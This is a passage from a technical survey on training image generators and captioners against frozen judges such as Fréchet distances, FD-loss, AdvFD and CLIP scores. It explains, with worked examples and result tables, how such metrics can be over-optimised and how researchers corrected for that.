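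The discriminator in this comparison was also built on a frozen network, DINOv2, whose features it passed to a small set of trainable layers. Discriminators that Lin and colleagues trained entirely from scratch barely improved DeCo's FID, which stayed between 32.5 and 33.5, while those built on frozen pretrained networks lowered it to between 28.6 and 31.0. Frozen features were useful in both approaches, but in the more successful one, the layers that turned those features into a score kept adapting as the generator changed.

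## Matching whole sets of images in a frozen feature space

A perceptual loss needs a target image for every output, but a generator that starts from random noise has no photograph to reproduce. Its images should instead resemble real ones as a set. A frozen network can turn each image into a vector of features, and training can then reduce the difference between the statistics of the generated features and those of the real ones. The loss depends on the whole set, so no image has a score of its own. For example, darkening one picture lowers the loss if the set has too few dark pictures and raises it if the set has too many.

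### The Fréchet distance

The usual measure is the Fréchet distance. It reduces each set of features to a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. With r for real images and g for generated ones, the formula is

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

The trace, Tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root. With only one feature, the formula becomes

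FD = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²,

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs, but 4 and 1 in generated images. The distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that always made the same picture would have a standard deviation of 0, so its distance would be at least 4 even if the mean were right. The Fréchet distance therefore penalises the kind of collapse that Clark and colleagues saw when they maximised an aesthetic score.

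For two normal distributions, the formula gives the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. But real features may not be normally distributed. Suppose half of the real data have the value −1 and half have +1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, the same as for a standard normal distribution, so the formula gives a distance of zero between the two. Yet about two thirds of the normal distribution lies between −1 and +1, where there are no real data. If −1 stood for cats and +1 for dogs, a generator could get a perfect score while mostly producing animals in between.

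Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, saw this limitation when they trained simple networks to reproduce points along a spiral embedded in 64 dimensions. The network trained on the Fréchet distance did not trace the spiral at any batch size, because a mean and a covariance cannot describe its shape.

### How FD-loss made the distance trainable

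FID, the Fréchet distance in the features of the classifier Inception-v3, has been the standard test for image generators since 2017. Every term in the formula has a gradient, so researchers could in principle train on it, but the number of images required made this impractical. Inception produces 2,048 features per image, and their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a batch of 1,024 images. Evaluations normally use 50,000 generated images, but running a backward pass through that many at every training step would take far too much computation.

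*Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) presented a fast way to compute the gradient of FID and used FID as an additional loss for GANs. This improved the GANs' FID, but the method estimated FID's statistics from a single batch.

In April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, introduced FD-loss, which takes its statistics from many batches and its gradients from only the current one. It fine-tunes a generator that has already finished its normal training. Before fine-tuning begins, the frozen network processes the real images once, and the program stores their mean and covariance. The starting generator also makes a large set of images, usually 50,000, to provide the first estimate of its own statistics. Each training step then works as follows:

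1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images from random noise.
2. The frozen network computes their features.
3. The program combines these features with information from earlier batches. One version keeps a queue of recent features, adding the new ones and dropping the oldest. The other keeps running averages.
4. The program computes the Fréchet distance between the combined statistics and the stored statistics of the real images.
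5. The backward pass treats everything from earlier batches as constant. It runs through the current batch's features and the frozen network to the generator.
6. The generator's weights take a step, and the program saves the updated queue or averages.

The running-average version stores the mean μ and the matrix M, which is the average product of each pair of features:

μ_new = β μ_old + (1 − β) μ_batch
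M_new = β M_old + (1 − β) M_batch
Σ_new = M_new − μ_new μ_newᵀ

Suppose a feature's mean over all the generator's images is correct at 5, but one batch averages 4. A loss based on that batch alone would have a squared error of 1 and would push the generator to correct a fault it does not have. With β = 0.9, the estimated mean is 4.9 and the squared error is only 0.01.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the smallest Pixel MeanFlow generator, which has 118 million weights. With Inception as the judge and statistics from the current batch alone, FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89. A queue of 500,000 was less effective, giving an FID of 1.22, because many of its features came from outdated versions of the generator. Running averages with β = 0.999 gave the best result, 0.81.

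The method can also turn a many-step generator into a single-step one. JiT, another generator that works directly on pixels, normally takes 50 steps. When Yang and colleagues ran the middle-sized version for one step, its FID was 291.59. Training with FD-loss lowered this to 0.77. By November 2026, researchers had adapted the loss to other parts of image processing. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) uses it to train the decoders of latent generators, and *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss* (2026) applies it to enlarging images.

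### Different judges give different generators

FD-loss works with any frozen network that produces features, so Yang and colleagues could train the same generator against several judges and compare the results. Raw Fréchet distances are not comparable between networks. Real validation images, which ImageNet keeps separate from its training images, have a distance from the training set of 56.87 in ConvNeXt's features but only 0.04 in those of MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation images' distance:

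ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

A ratio of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation images. The six-network ratio is the average of the ratios for Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. When training uses several networks as judges, FD-loss divides each distance by roughly its own current value, so that no network dominates just because its distances are larger.

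The table shows the results for the small Pixel MeanFlow generator. Lower is better throughout, and none of the runs used CLIP for training.

| Judge used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
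| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2 + Inception | 0.89 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP 2 + Inception + MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception cut FID by three quarters but the six-network ratio by only about a fifth. Training on SigLIP 2 more than doubled FID but cut the ratio by more than half. Choosing between these two generators by FID would therefore mean picking the one that does worse on most of the other networks. Yang and colleagues also judged from sample images that training on the newer networks gave objects better structure than training on Inception.

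The six-network ratio overstates the gain from training on SigLIP 2, because SigLIP 2 is one of the six networks. The SigLIP 2 ratio fell from 31.03 to 3.61, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in the average. A fairer comparison uses only the four networks that neither generator was trained on. Their average ratio is 12.29 for the starting generator, 9.59 after training on Inception and 6.72 after training on SigLIP 2. The generators rank in the same order as they do on all six networks, but the gap is smaller.

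### Why people still preferred real photographs

Real validation images have an FID of 1.68 rather than zero because they are a different sample from the training images used as the reference. Several generators trained with FD-loss score well below 1.68, with the lowest at 0.72, so by this measure their images match the training set more closely than real validation images do.

Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of image grids, each with nine pictures of the same ImageNet class, and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked more realistic. Participants preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the original versions in all three families tested. But they still chose real photographs over the best generator more often than not, even though its FID was only 0.77. The six-network ratio was consistent with this preference, at 1.89 for that generator and 1 for the real photographs.

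FID can also rise while individual images get better. To find out why, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the Fréchet distance into contributions from different directions in feature space. Write T(x) for the point to which the cheapest rearrangement moves a real feature vector x. The contribution of a direction w, a vector of length 1, is

FD(w) = average of ( w · (x − T(x)) )²

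By Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. If two sets have the same spread but their means differ by 3 in one feature and by 1 in another, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10, and 90 per cent of it comes from the first feature.

Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The FID was 14.6, and 24 per cent of it lay along one of 2,048 directions. They used CLIP to find descriptions that matched the photographs at either end of this direction. The direction ran mainly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, although this description fit only approximately. The generated pictures were simpler than COCO's on average.

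Increasing the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 improved the images' scores from ImageReward, a model of human preference, but also raised FID. Two thirds of the rise lay along the same direction, because the images became even simpler. Training a generator to lower this FID would push it toward busier scenes. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate COCO, but how busy a scene is has little to do with how good the picture looks.

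The same analysis shows how much the Fréchet distance depends on the frozen network. Researchers often evaluate video generators with this distance in the features of I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. Lee and Kim added motion blur that changed from frame to frame, which made real videos flicker. In I3D's features, the main direction associated with flicker accounted for 2 per cent of the distance, and the main direction for the blur itself accounted for 33 per cent. In the features of VideoMAE-v2, a video network trained without labels, flicker accounted for 47 per cent and blur for 6 per cent. With the same formula, training a generator against I3D would therefore discourage flicker much less than training it against VideoMAE-v2.

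The decomposition can also correct a wrong guess about what a score measures. Lee and Kim found that for one protein generator, about two thirds of the Fréchet distance lay along a direction associated with structures that were too regular. Only 5.5 per cent lay along the contrast between beta sheets and alpha helices, the two main folding patterns, although earlier researchers had partly blamed a shortage of beta sheets for the poor scores of protein generators.

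### Exploiting a fixed distance

In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues showed directly that images can get worse while FID improves. They left the small Pixel MeanFlow generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its images. The pattern they found was plainly visible but cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

Ordinary training can go wrong in a similar way. Gao and colleagues trained the smallest JiT generator with FD-loss on Inception features alone. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4 per cent while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 per cent. They call this Fréchet hacking. The higher CLIP ratio does not prove that the images looked worse to people, since CLIP has blind spots too. But Yang and colleagues had already found that the same kind of training lowered this generator's FID from 3.71 to 0.76 and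 raised its six-network ratio from 15.65 to 22.48. By that broader measure the generator got worse, although it now made each image in one step instead of 50.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately produced an extreme case by optimising Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. One of these, the Inception Score, is high when the classifier assigns confident labels to individual images and varied labels across the set. It reached 660, compared with 232 for real images. FID was 2.09, still better than the starting generator's 3.31, but the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and the six-network ratio had risen to 50.66.

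### AdvFD: adding a judge that keeps learning

Gao and colleagues blame these failures on the judge being fixed, since the differences it misses then never change. AdvFD keeps the three frozen networks from the last trained row of the table above and adds a trainable second copy of Inception. Training alternates between two updates. The first trains the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in the features of all four networks. The second, made once for every two generator updates, trains the extra copy of Inception to increase that distance in its own features. The copy can therefore learn features that reveal differences the generator has left uncorrected.

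The arrangement resembles a GAN, except that the extra network only supplies features instead of giving each image a score, as a discriminator does. The features are still compared using the Fréchet formula.

The extra network can therefore increase the distance simply by making all its features larger. In the earlier example, the feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for real images, and 4 and 1 for generated ones. Doubling the feature changes these to 10 and 4 for real images, and 8 and 2 for generated ones. The distance rises from 2 to 8, although the doubled feature contains no new information about the images.

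AdvFD closes the loophole by whitening the features. It subtracts the real images' mean and rescales the result so that the real features have a variance of 1 and no correlation with each other:

whitened feature = (feature − μ_r) Σ_r^(−½)

In the example, the real images now have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the generated images have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whether or not the network doubled the feature first. AdvFD adds a small constant to the covariance and estimates the statistics over several batches, so the scaling cancels only approximately. Training the smallest JiT generator without whitening failed badly, with an FID of 10.69 and a six-network ratio of 58.50.

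The next table compares FD-loss with AdvFD. The held-out ratio is the average for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used in training.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss → AdvFD | Six-network ratio | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT, small | 1.00 → 0.79 | 5.53 → 3.92 | 8.45 → 6.03 |
| JiT, medium | 0.77 → 0.73 | 3.24 → 2.01 | 5.46 → 3.20 |
| JiT, large | 0.75 → 0.72 | 2.65 → 1.80 | 4.44 → 2.93 |
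| Pixel MeanFlow, small | 0.85 → 0.81 | 3.50 → 3.32 | 4.49 → 4.22 |
| Pixel MeanFlow, medium | 0.78 → 0.77 | 2.09 → 1.89 | 2.72 → 2.57 |
| Pixel MeanFlow, large | 0.77 → 0.74 | 1.89 → 1.74 | 2.69 → 2.50 |

AdvFD improved every score. The held-out ratio fell by 29 to 41 per cent for JiT but by only 6 or 7 per cent for Pixel MeanFlow, which could already generate images in one step. The evaluation relies on Fréchet measures and sample images, so it does not show how much of the gain people would notice.

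To test whether the learning itself mattered, Gao and colleagues added the same extra copy of Inception but kept it frozen. The small JiT generator's six-network ratio rose from 5.53 to 11.02, and they take this as evidence that a fixed judge is the problem. The figures fit that explanation poorly. If the generator had been exploiting its judges, their scores should have improved while the held-out ones got worse. Instead, the average ratio on the three networks it was still training on worsened from 2.61 to 13.33, while the held-out ratio hardly changed, from 8.45 to 8.71. It seems more likely that the extra frozen term conflicted with the others or outweighed them. Letting the extra network learn clearly helped, but this control does not show why.

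### One frozen judge or several

Most of the evidence favours using several judges. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on three networks gave the lowest six-network ratio and the lowest ratio for CLIP, which was not one of the three. The small JiT generator's six-network ratio rose to 22.48 when it trained on Inception alone, but was 5.53 when it trained with three judges.

Adding a judge does not always help. Adding Inception to SigLIP 2 brought the small Pixel MeanFlow generator's FID back down but raised its CLIP ratio from 10.84 to 13.75. Part of the training now went into matching features that seem to carry little information about the remaining errors.

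One very good judge does not make the others unnecessary. Feng and colleagues trained a generator against DINOv2 alone until its images were almost as close to the training set, in DINOv2's features, as real validation images were. Its lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible keys. They then took the large Pixel MeanFlow generator that Yang and colleagues had trained against three judges and trained it further against ten, giving more weight to the judges in whose features the generated images were furthest from real ones. They measured the results with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares sets of features along many random directions, again scaled so that real validation images score 1. The average over the ten training judges fell from about 2.08 to 1.20. Over four networks not used in the training, it fell from 1.98 to 1.54, about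 half as much.

That experiment also replaced the Fréchet formula with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that compares individual feature vectors instead of summaries, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the extra judges. PickScore, the preference model, scored the new images higher than the starting generator's in 71.2 per cent of pairs. It also scored them higher than real photographs in most classes. That result needs checking with people, because participants in the earlier study preferred real photographs to the starting generator's images.

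Some blind spots come from the formula used to compare features rather than from the judge. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the features with several normal distributions instead of one. Two narrow ones, centred on −1 and +1, could distinguish the cats and dogs of the earlier example from the animals in between. With the same three frozen judges as FD-loss, this method lowered the large JiT generator's held-out ratio from 4.44 to 2.57, compared with 2.93 for AdvFD. For the large Pixel MeanFlow generator, the ratio was 1.88, compared with 2.50 for AdvFD. Improving the formula while keeping the judges frozen therefore helped more than adding a judge that keeps learning, as AdvFD does, which makes it doubtful that freezing is the main problem.

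Comparing sets of images also cannot show whether a text-to-image generator matched each image to its prompt, however many image judges are used. If a generator draws a cat when asked for a dog and a dog when asked for a cat, the set of images, and therefore the distance, is the same as if it had drawn both correctly. Feng and colleagues therefore joined each image's features to those of its caption before comparing the sets. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the objects, colours and positions in the prompt, this raised the score of a one-step generator from 0.801 to 0.826. Zhang and colleagues made the same change to their own method, and the score rose from 0.856 to 0.900.

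## CLIP's text-image score as a training signal

Perceptual losses and Fréchet distances compare a generator's output with real images, but a CLIP score needs only a sentence. CLIP's text network embeds the sentence once, and each generated image can then be scored against that embedding. People can therefore train a generator to produce things that nobody has photographed, though the results depend on what CLIP learned from its training captions.

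### How CLIP learned to match images and texts

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, which was inefficient because the texts that accompany pictures on the web vary so widely. CLIP is instead trained on the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text. Switching to this task from predicting an unordered list of the caption's words made learning about four times as efficient.

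For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the cosine sᵢⱼ between every image i and every text j. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right text for image i, and the second is the probability of the right image for text i. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in cosine changes these probabilities. Training adjusts τ along with CLIP's weights, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable, and used batches of 32,768 pairs.

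Suppose a batch has two image-text pairs, and the cosine similarity is 0.30 for both correct matches and 0.20 for both wrong ones. CLIP's starting temperature scales the gap of 0.10 to 1.43, which gives the right text a probability of 81 per cent. With a multiplier of 100, the gap becomes 10 and the probability exceeds 99.99 per cent. Adding the same amount to all four cosines would not change the loss, so training determines which pairs score higher than others but does not set an absolute level for a good score.

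The loss also depends on the wrong texts in the batch, most of which describe something else entirely. CLIP can nearly always match a photograph of a black dog and a white cat with its caption just by detecting a dog and a cat. A caption with the two colours swapped will seldom appear in the same batch, so training does little to teach CLIP the difference.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a measure of caption quality:

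CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text embeddings can range from −1 to 1, but "CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" reports that none of the observed values were negative and most lay between 0 and about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of captions.

Earlier measures score a caption by comparing it with several that people have written for the same image. CLIPScore needs no human captions, yet it agreed better with human ratings. On one set of expert ratings, its rank correlation was 51.2 (out of 100), compared with 44.9 for SPICE, a standard measure that compared each caption with four or five human ones. When Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on true captions and copies with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored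 higher 87.2 per cent of the time. CLIPScore did less well on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture.

None of those captions came from a system trained to raise its CLIP score.

### Optimising one image at a time

The first generators guided by CLIP appeared in 2021, and most did not train a network. Ryan Murdock's *The Big Sleep* and Katherine Crowson's *VQGAN + CLIP* start from a finished image generator and search for an input, called a latent code, whose image matches a sentence. At each step the generator makes an image from the code w, CLIP scores it, and the gradient runs back through both frozen networks to w:

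new w = old w − step size × gradient of [ 1 − cos( E_I(G(w)), E_T(t) ) ]

E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text networks, G is the generator and t is the sentence. StyleCLIP, by Or Patashnik and colleagues, used this method among others to edit images from StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces. Editing only the code limits the results to images the generator can already produce, so with a generator trained on dogs, this method can change a dog's expression but cannot produce a cat.

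Optimising the pixels or the generator's weights removes that limit and the protection it gave. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of them by 0.001 alters the cosine by a millionth, then changing all of them by 0.001, each in the direction that raises the cosine, increases it by 0.15. That is a large gain, since the cosine usually peaks near 0.4, and no viewer would notice the change to the image. CLIP learned from ordinary web images, so nothing in its training kept its scores sensible for such pixel patterns.

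One common defence is to score many random crops of the image and use the average. A pattern tuned to one exact pixel alignment tends to lose its effect when the crop shifts or changes size. If the pattern adds 0.10 to the score of one crop in ten and nothing to the rest, it raises the average by only 0.01, whereas a visible dog that adds 0.05 to every crop raises it by 0.05. Random cropping was also the only alteration Radford and colleagues applied to CLIP's training images, so the crops resemble its training data. However, because each crop has to match the whole sentence, the method can favour repeating the subject across the picture.

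### StyleGAN-NADA and the directional loss

Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, went on to train the generator itself. They wanted to turn a network that draws dogs into one that draws cats, or a network for photographs into one for sketches, without showing it a single example. The obvious loss is the one from the previous method, now used to change the generator's weights:

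L_global = 1 − cos( E_I(G(w)), E_T(t) )

Gal and colleagues found that training a generator to raise its CLIP score for a text failed in every domain they tried. The generator raised its score by adding pixel-level patterns instead of drawing what the text described. Its images also became less varied, as happened when Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score. Gal and colleagues plotted the embeddings of images from a dog generator trained towards "Cat" and found that they had collapsed into one small region.

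Their solution compares changes instead of positions. They keep a frozen copy of the original generator and give both copies the same latent code. The change between the two images should then point the same way in CLIP's embedding space as the change between two texts:

ΔT = E_T("cat") − E_T("dog")
ΔI = E_I(G_train(w)) − E_I(G_frozen(w))
L_direction = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| |ΔT|)

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The first coordinate stands for pose and the second for how cat-like a picture is. The example leaves out the scaling of embeddings to length 1. The text "dog" is at (2, 0) and "cat" is at (2, 2), so ΔT is (0, 2). The frozen generator draws two dogs in different poses, at (1, 0) and (3, 0). The table gives the average loss for two possible results of training.

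| Images after training | Global loss | Directional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two different cats, at (1, 2) and (3, 2) | 0.035 | 0 |
| The same cat twice, at (2, 2) | 0 | 0.106 |

The global loss is lower for the repeated cat, because its embedding matches the text's exactly. The directional loss is lower for the two different cats, because each keeps its dog's pose and its embedding moves parallel to ΔT. Two dogs with different embeddings cannot both reach the same cat by moving parallel to ΔT. Gal and colleagues argue that the directional loss also makes hidden pixel patterns harder to find, since they would have to shift CLIP's embedding in the right direction for every latent code.

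The directional loss, however, does not measure how far an image has moved. Two dogs that have barely changed, at (1, 0.2) and (3, 0.2), also have a loss of zero. This may be one reason the dog generator produced a mixture of cats, dogs and animals in between after training towards "cat". Gal and colleagues fixed that with a second network that steers latent codes towards the cats.

They also limited which weights could change. Before each training step, they optimised a few latent codes against the global loss, noted which generator layers responded most, and trained only those layers. With both measures, training usually took a few minutes. In a survey with 1,200 responses, people preferred the resulting cat images to those from most methods trained on five or ten real cat photographs. The images were also more varied than those from methods trained on a hundred photographs.

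*A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes a later version of this idea that replaces ΔT with the direction from the generator's average image to one example picture, so it again needs a target image, but only one. Plain cosine similarity also remained in use. For example, *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used it as the reward for training a simulated robot.

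### GLIDE and the problem of grading with a similar judge

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, tested CLIP's gradient on a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion weights. They used it while generating images, not to train the generator, whose weights stayed the same. At each denoising step, CLIP guidance shifts the predicted mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner image towards a higher score:

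μ̂ = μ + s Σ ∇( f(xₜ) · g(c) )

Here f(xₜ) is CLIP's embedding of the current noisy image, g(c) is its embedding of the caption, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength of the guidance. Ordinary CLIP models are not trained on noisy images, so Nichol and colleagues trained their own CLIP models that were. These guided better than the public models, which had needed additions such as random changes to the image and perceptual losses.

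The alternative, classifier-free guidance, uses no judge. The diffusion model predicts the noise once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and the method exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, empty) + s [ ε(xₜ, caption) − ε(xₜ, empty) ]

CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further for the same FID, but human raters disagreed with the CLIP score. They compared pairs of images for realism and for fit to the caption, and Nichol and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

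| Elo score for | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to caption | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |
| Realism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 71 per cent of comparisons on realism and 62 per cent on fit to the caption. CLIP-guided images would still beat unguided ones on fit about 69 per cent of the time. But the CLIP score, which is supposed to measure fit to the caption, ranked the two kinds of guidance in the wrong order on it.

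The final scores came from a different CLIP model than the one that guided the images. It was smaller, had different weights and had never trained on noisy images. However, both models had learned the same matching task, and half of the guiding model's training data came from the scoring model's dataset. Nichol and colleagues suspected that guidance had produced images that both models scored too highly. The human ratings fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they show that the score was wrong but not why. Either way, a second CLIP model is a poor held-out judge of images optimised against the first.

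### A captioner that lost its grammar

CLIP can also score different texts for a fixed image. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) used these scores to train a captioner, a network that describes images. Captioners usually learn to imitate captions written by people, which tend to name the main object and omit details. Rewarding a high CLIPScore should favour details that distinguish one image from others. Because a caption consists of discrete words, gradients cannot pass through it in the usual way, so the paper used a policy gradient.

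Cho and colleagues first trained their captioner to imitate human captions for 15 passes through the data, then trained it on a reward for another 25. The table compares several rewards. CIDEr measures overlap with human captions of the same image. Retrieval is the percentage of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the right image first. The last column compares the captions with detailed descriptions that the team collected for this purpose.

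| Training after imitation | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Retrieval | Match to detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 | 13.9 |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| CLIPScore + grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 | 19.3 |

When CLIPScore was the only reward, the captions became more specific but ungrammatical. One description of an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP had learned to tell matching texts from unrelated ones, and grammar seldom helps with that. This rarely matters for captions written by people, which are usually grammatical. The captioner wrote normal sentences after the first stage of training, when it learned from human examples, but it lost that ability once CLIPScore replaced those examples.

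The retrieval scores would not have revealed the problem, because the retrieval test also uses a CLIP model and also fails to penalize garbled text. Human captions scored only 29.5 on this test, much lower than the garbled captions.

To correct the judge, Cho and colleagues took human captions and spoiled them by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They added a small network on top of CLIP's text embedding to estimate the probability g(c) that a caption c was grammatical. They then trained this network and CLIP's text network together, using the original matching loss as well so that CLIP would not forget how to match. The image network stayed fixed. After that they froze the judge again and trained a captioner on

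reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g(c)

The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". Overlap with human captions recovered from 11.2 to 71.0, and retrieval remained better than with human captions. Adding CIDEr to the reward also restored the grammar, but most of the gain in detail was lost.

People preferred the corrected captioner in 51.0 per cent of comparisons with the one trained on CIDEr, and preferred the CIDEr captioner in 30.8 per cent, with the rest tied. The margin was smaller against the captioner trained only to imitate human captions, at 49.0 to 41.8 per cent. The raters did not see captions from the captioner trained on plain CLIPScore, so the evidence that the correction improved on it comes from the automatic measures and the examples. The method also relied on knowing what had gone wrong, since Cho and colleagues chose the corrupted captions after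 seeing which mistakes the captioner made.

### Word order, attributes, positions and numbers

Grammar is one of several things that matter little in CLIP's matching task. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested for others by giving a judge one image with two texts, one right and one wrong, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. For comparison, they tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that processes images and text, using the probability it gave to the answer "Yes" when asked whether the image was a good picture of the text.

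| Ability | Test | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Winoground: the same elements, arranged differently | 55.4% | 83.4% |
| Attribute binding | SugarCrepe: attributes exchanged between objects | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| Spatial relations | WhatsUp: where an object is | 48.9% | 97.0% |
| Counting | CV-Count: how many objects there are | 57.8% | 70.5% |

CLIP did little better than guessing on three of the four tasks. Its counting result depends heavily on the test, since it reached 82.6 per cent on CountBench, a different set of pictures with up to ten objects. The comparison with Qwen suggests that some fixed judges can do these tasks. A generator trained to raise the CLIP score for "a cup to the left of a plate" would get almost no guidance about which side the cup should be on.

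Su and colleagues did not test negation, but CLIP's training gives reason to expect trouble with it too. Captions rarely say what a photograph lacks, so CLIP seldom had to distinguish "a street with no cars" from "a street with cars", and both texts mention cars.

Newer models have not solved the binding problem, at least when people use them the same way. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a successor to CLIP with additional training tasks and more carefully selected data, and *Long Story Short* (2025) reported strong results on Winoground for the first SigLIP. But Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, found that SigLIP 2 failed a stricter test. They rendered pairs of simple three-dimensional scenes that differed in one respect, such as which of two objects was red, and wrote two captions for each pair using the same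 words. A model passes only if it matches both images to the right captions and both captions to the right images.

Four random scores would pass 16.7 per cent of the time. CLIP passed 1.4 per cent of the time, the base version of SigLIP 2 4.5 per cent and its giant version 4.8 per cent. Results can fall below chance because one image often scores higher with both captions, which guarantees a failure. The scenes look unlike most web photographs, but CLIP also did poorly on a similar test with natural images, passing only 13.7 per cent of the examples in which elements of the caption were swapped.

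Miranda and colleagues attribute much of this to the use of a single cosine. They cut each image into overlapping crops, split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and found the crop that best matched each phrase. Their new score averages these best matches, including one for the full caption, and keeps the networks frozen. The table shows the percentage of examples passed with the single cosine and with matched phrases.

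| Model | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5 → 76.5 | 0.2 → 4.7 | 0.7 → 15.7 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 1.4 → 24.9 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 3.7 → 94.9 | 9.6 → 7.1 | 1.5 → 68.3 | 3.1 → 20.2 | 4.5 → 47.6 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 6.0 → 96.2 | 6.6 → 18.1 | 2.4 → 91.7 | 4.4 → 19.7 | 4.8 → 56.4 |

Colour improved most, and the successors gained far more than CLIP on material. Size and quantity stayed near or below chance. A crop of a single object shows nothing to compare its size with and cannot contain the whole group to be counted.

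Cropping helps match colours to objects by separating the objects, so the colour result doesn't prove that CLIP's own features record which object has which colour. Miranda and colleagues tested this more directly by training a small network to compare CLIP's frozen features for image patches and words. The network raised the pass rate from 1.4 to 15.1 per cent, while retraining all of CLIP on the same photographs and captions left it at 1.4. With Perception Encoder, another recent successor, the small network raised the rate from 8.5 to 30.0 per cent. The frozen features therefore hold some information that the single cosine loses, though CLIP's 15.1 per cent was still no better than random scores would achieve.

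### Words written in the picture

CLIP also responds to words written in an image, so an image generator could get a high score by writing the prompt's words instead of drawing what they describe. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes for *SCAM*, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They tested whether each model chose the object's name or the written word. OpenAI's larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, chose the object's name 99.1 per cent of the time when the writing was covered and 40.1 per cent when it was visible. A version of SigLIP fell from 99.2 to 81.4 per cent. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

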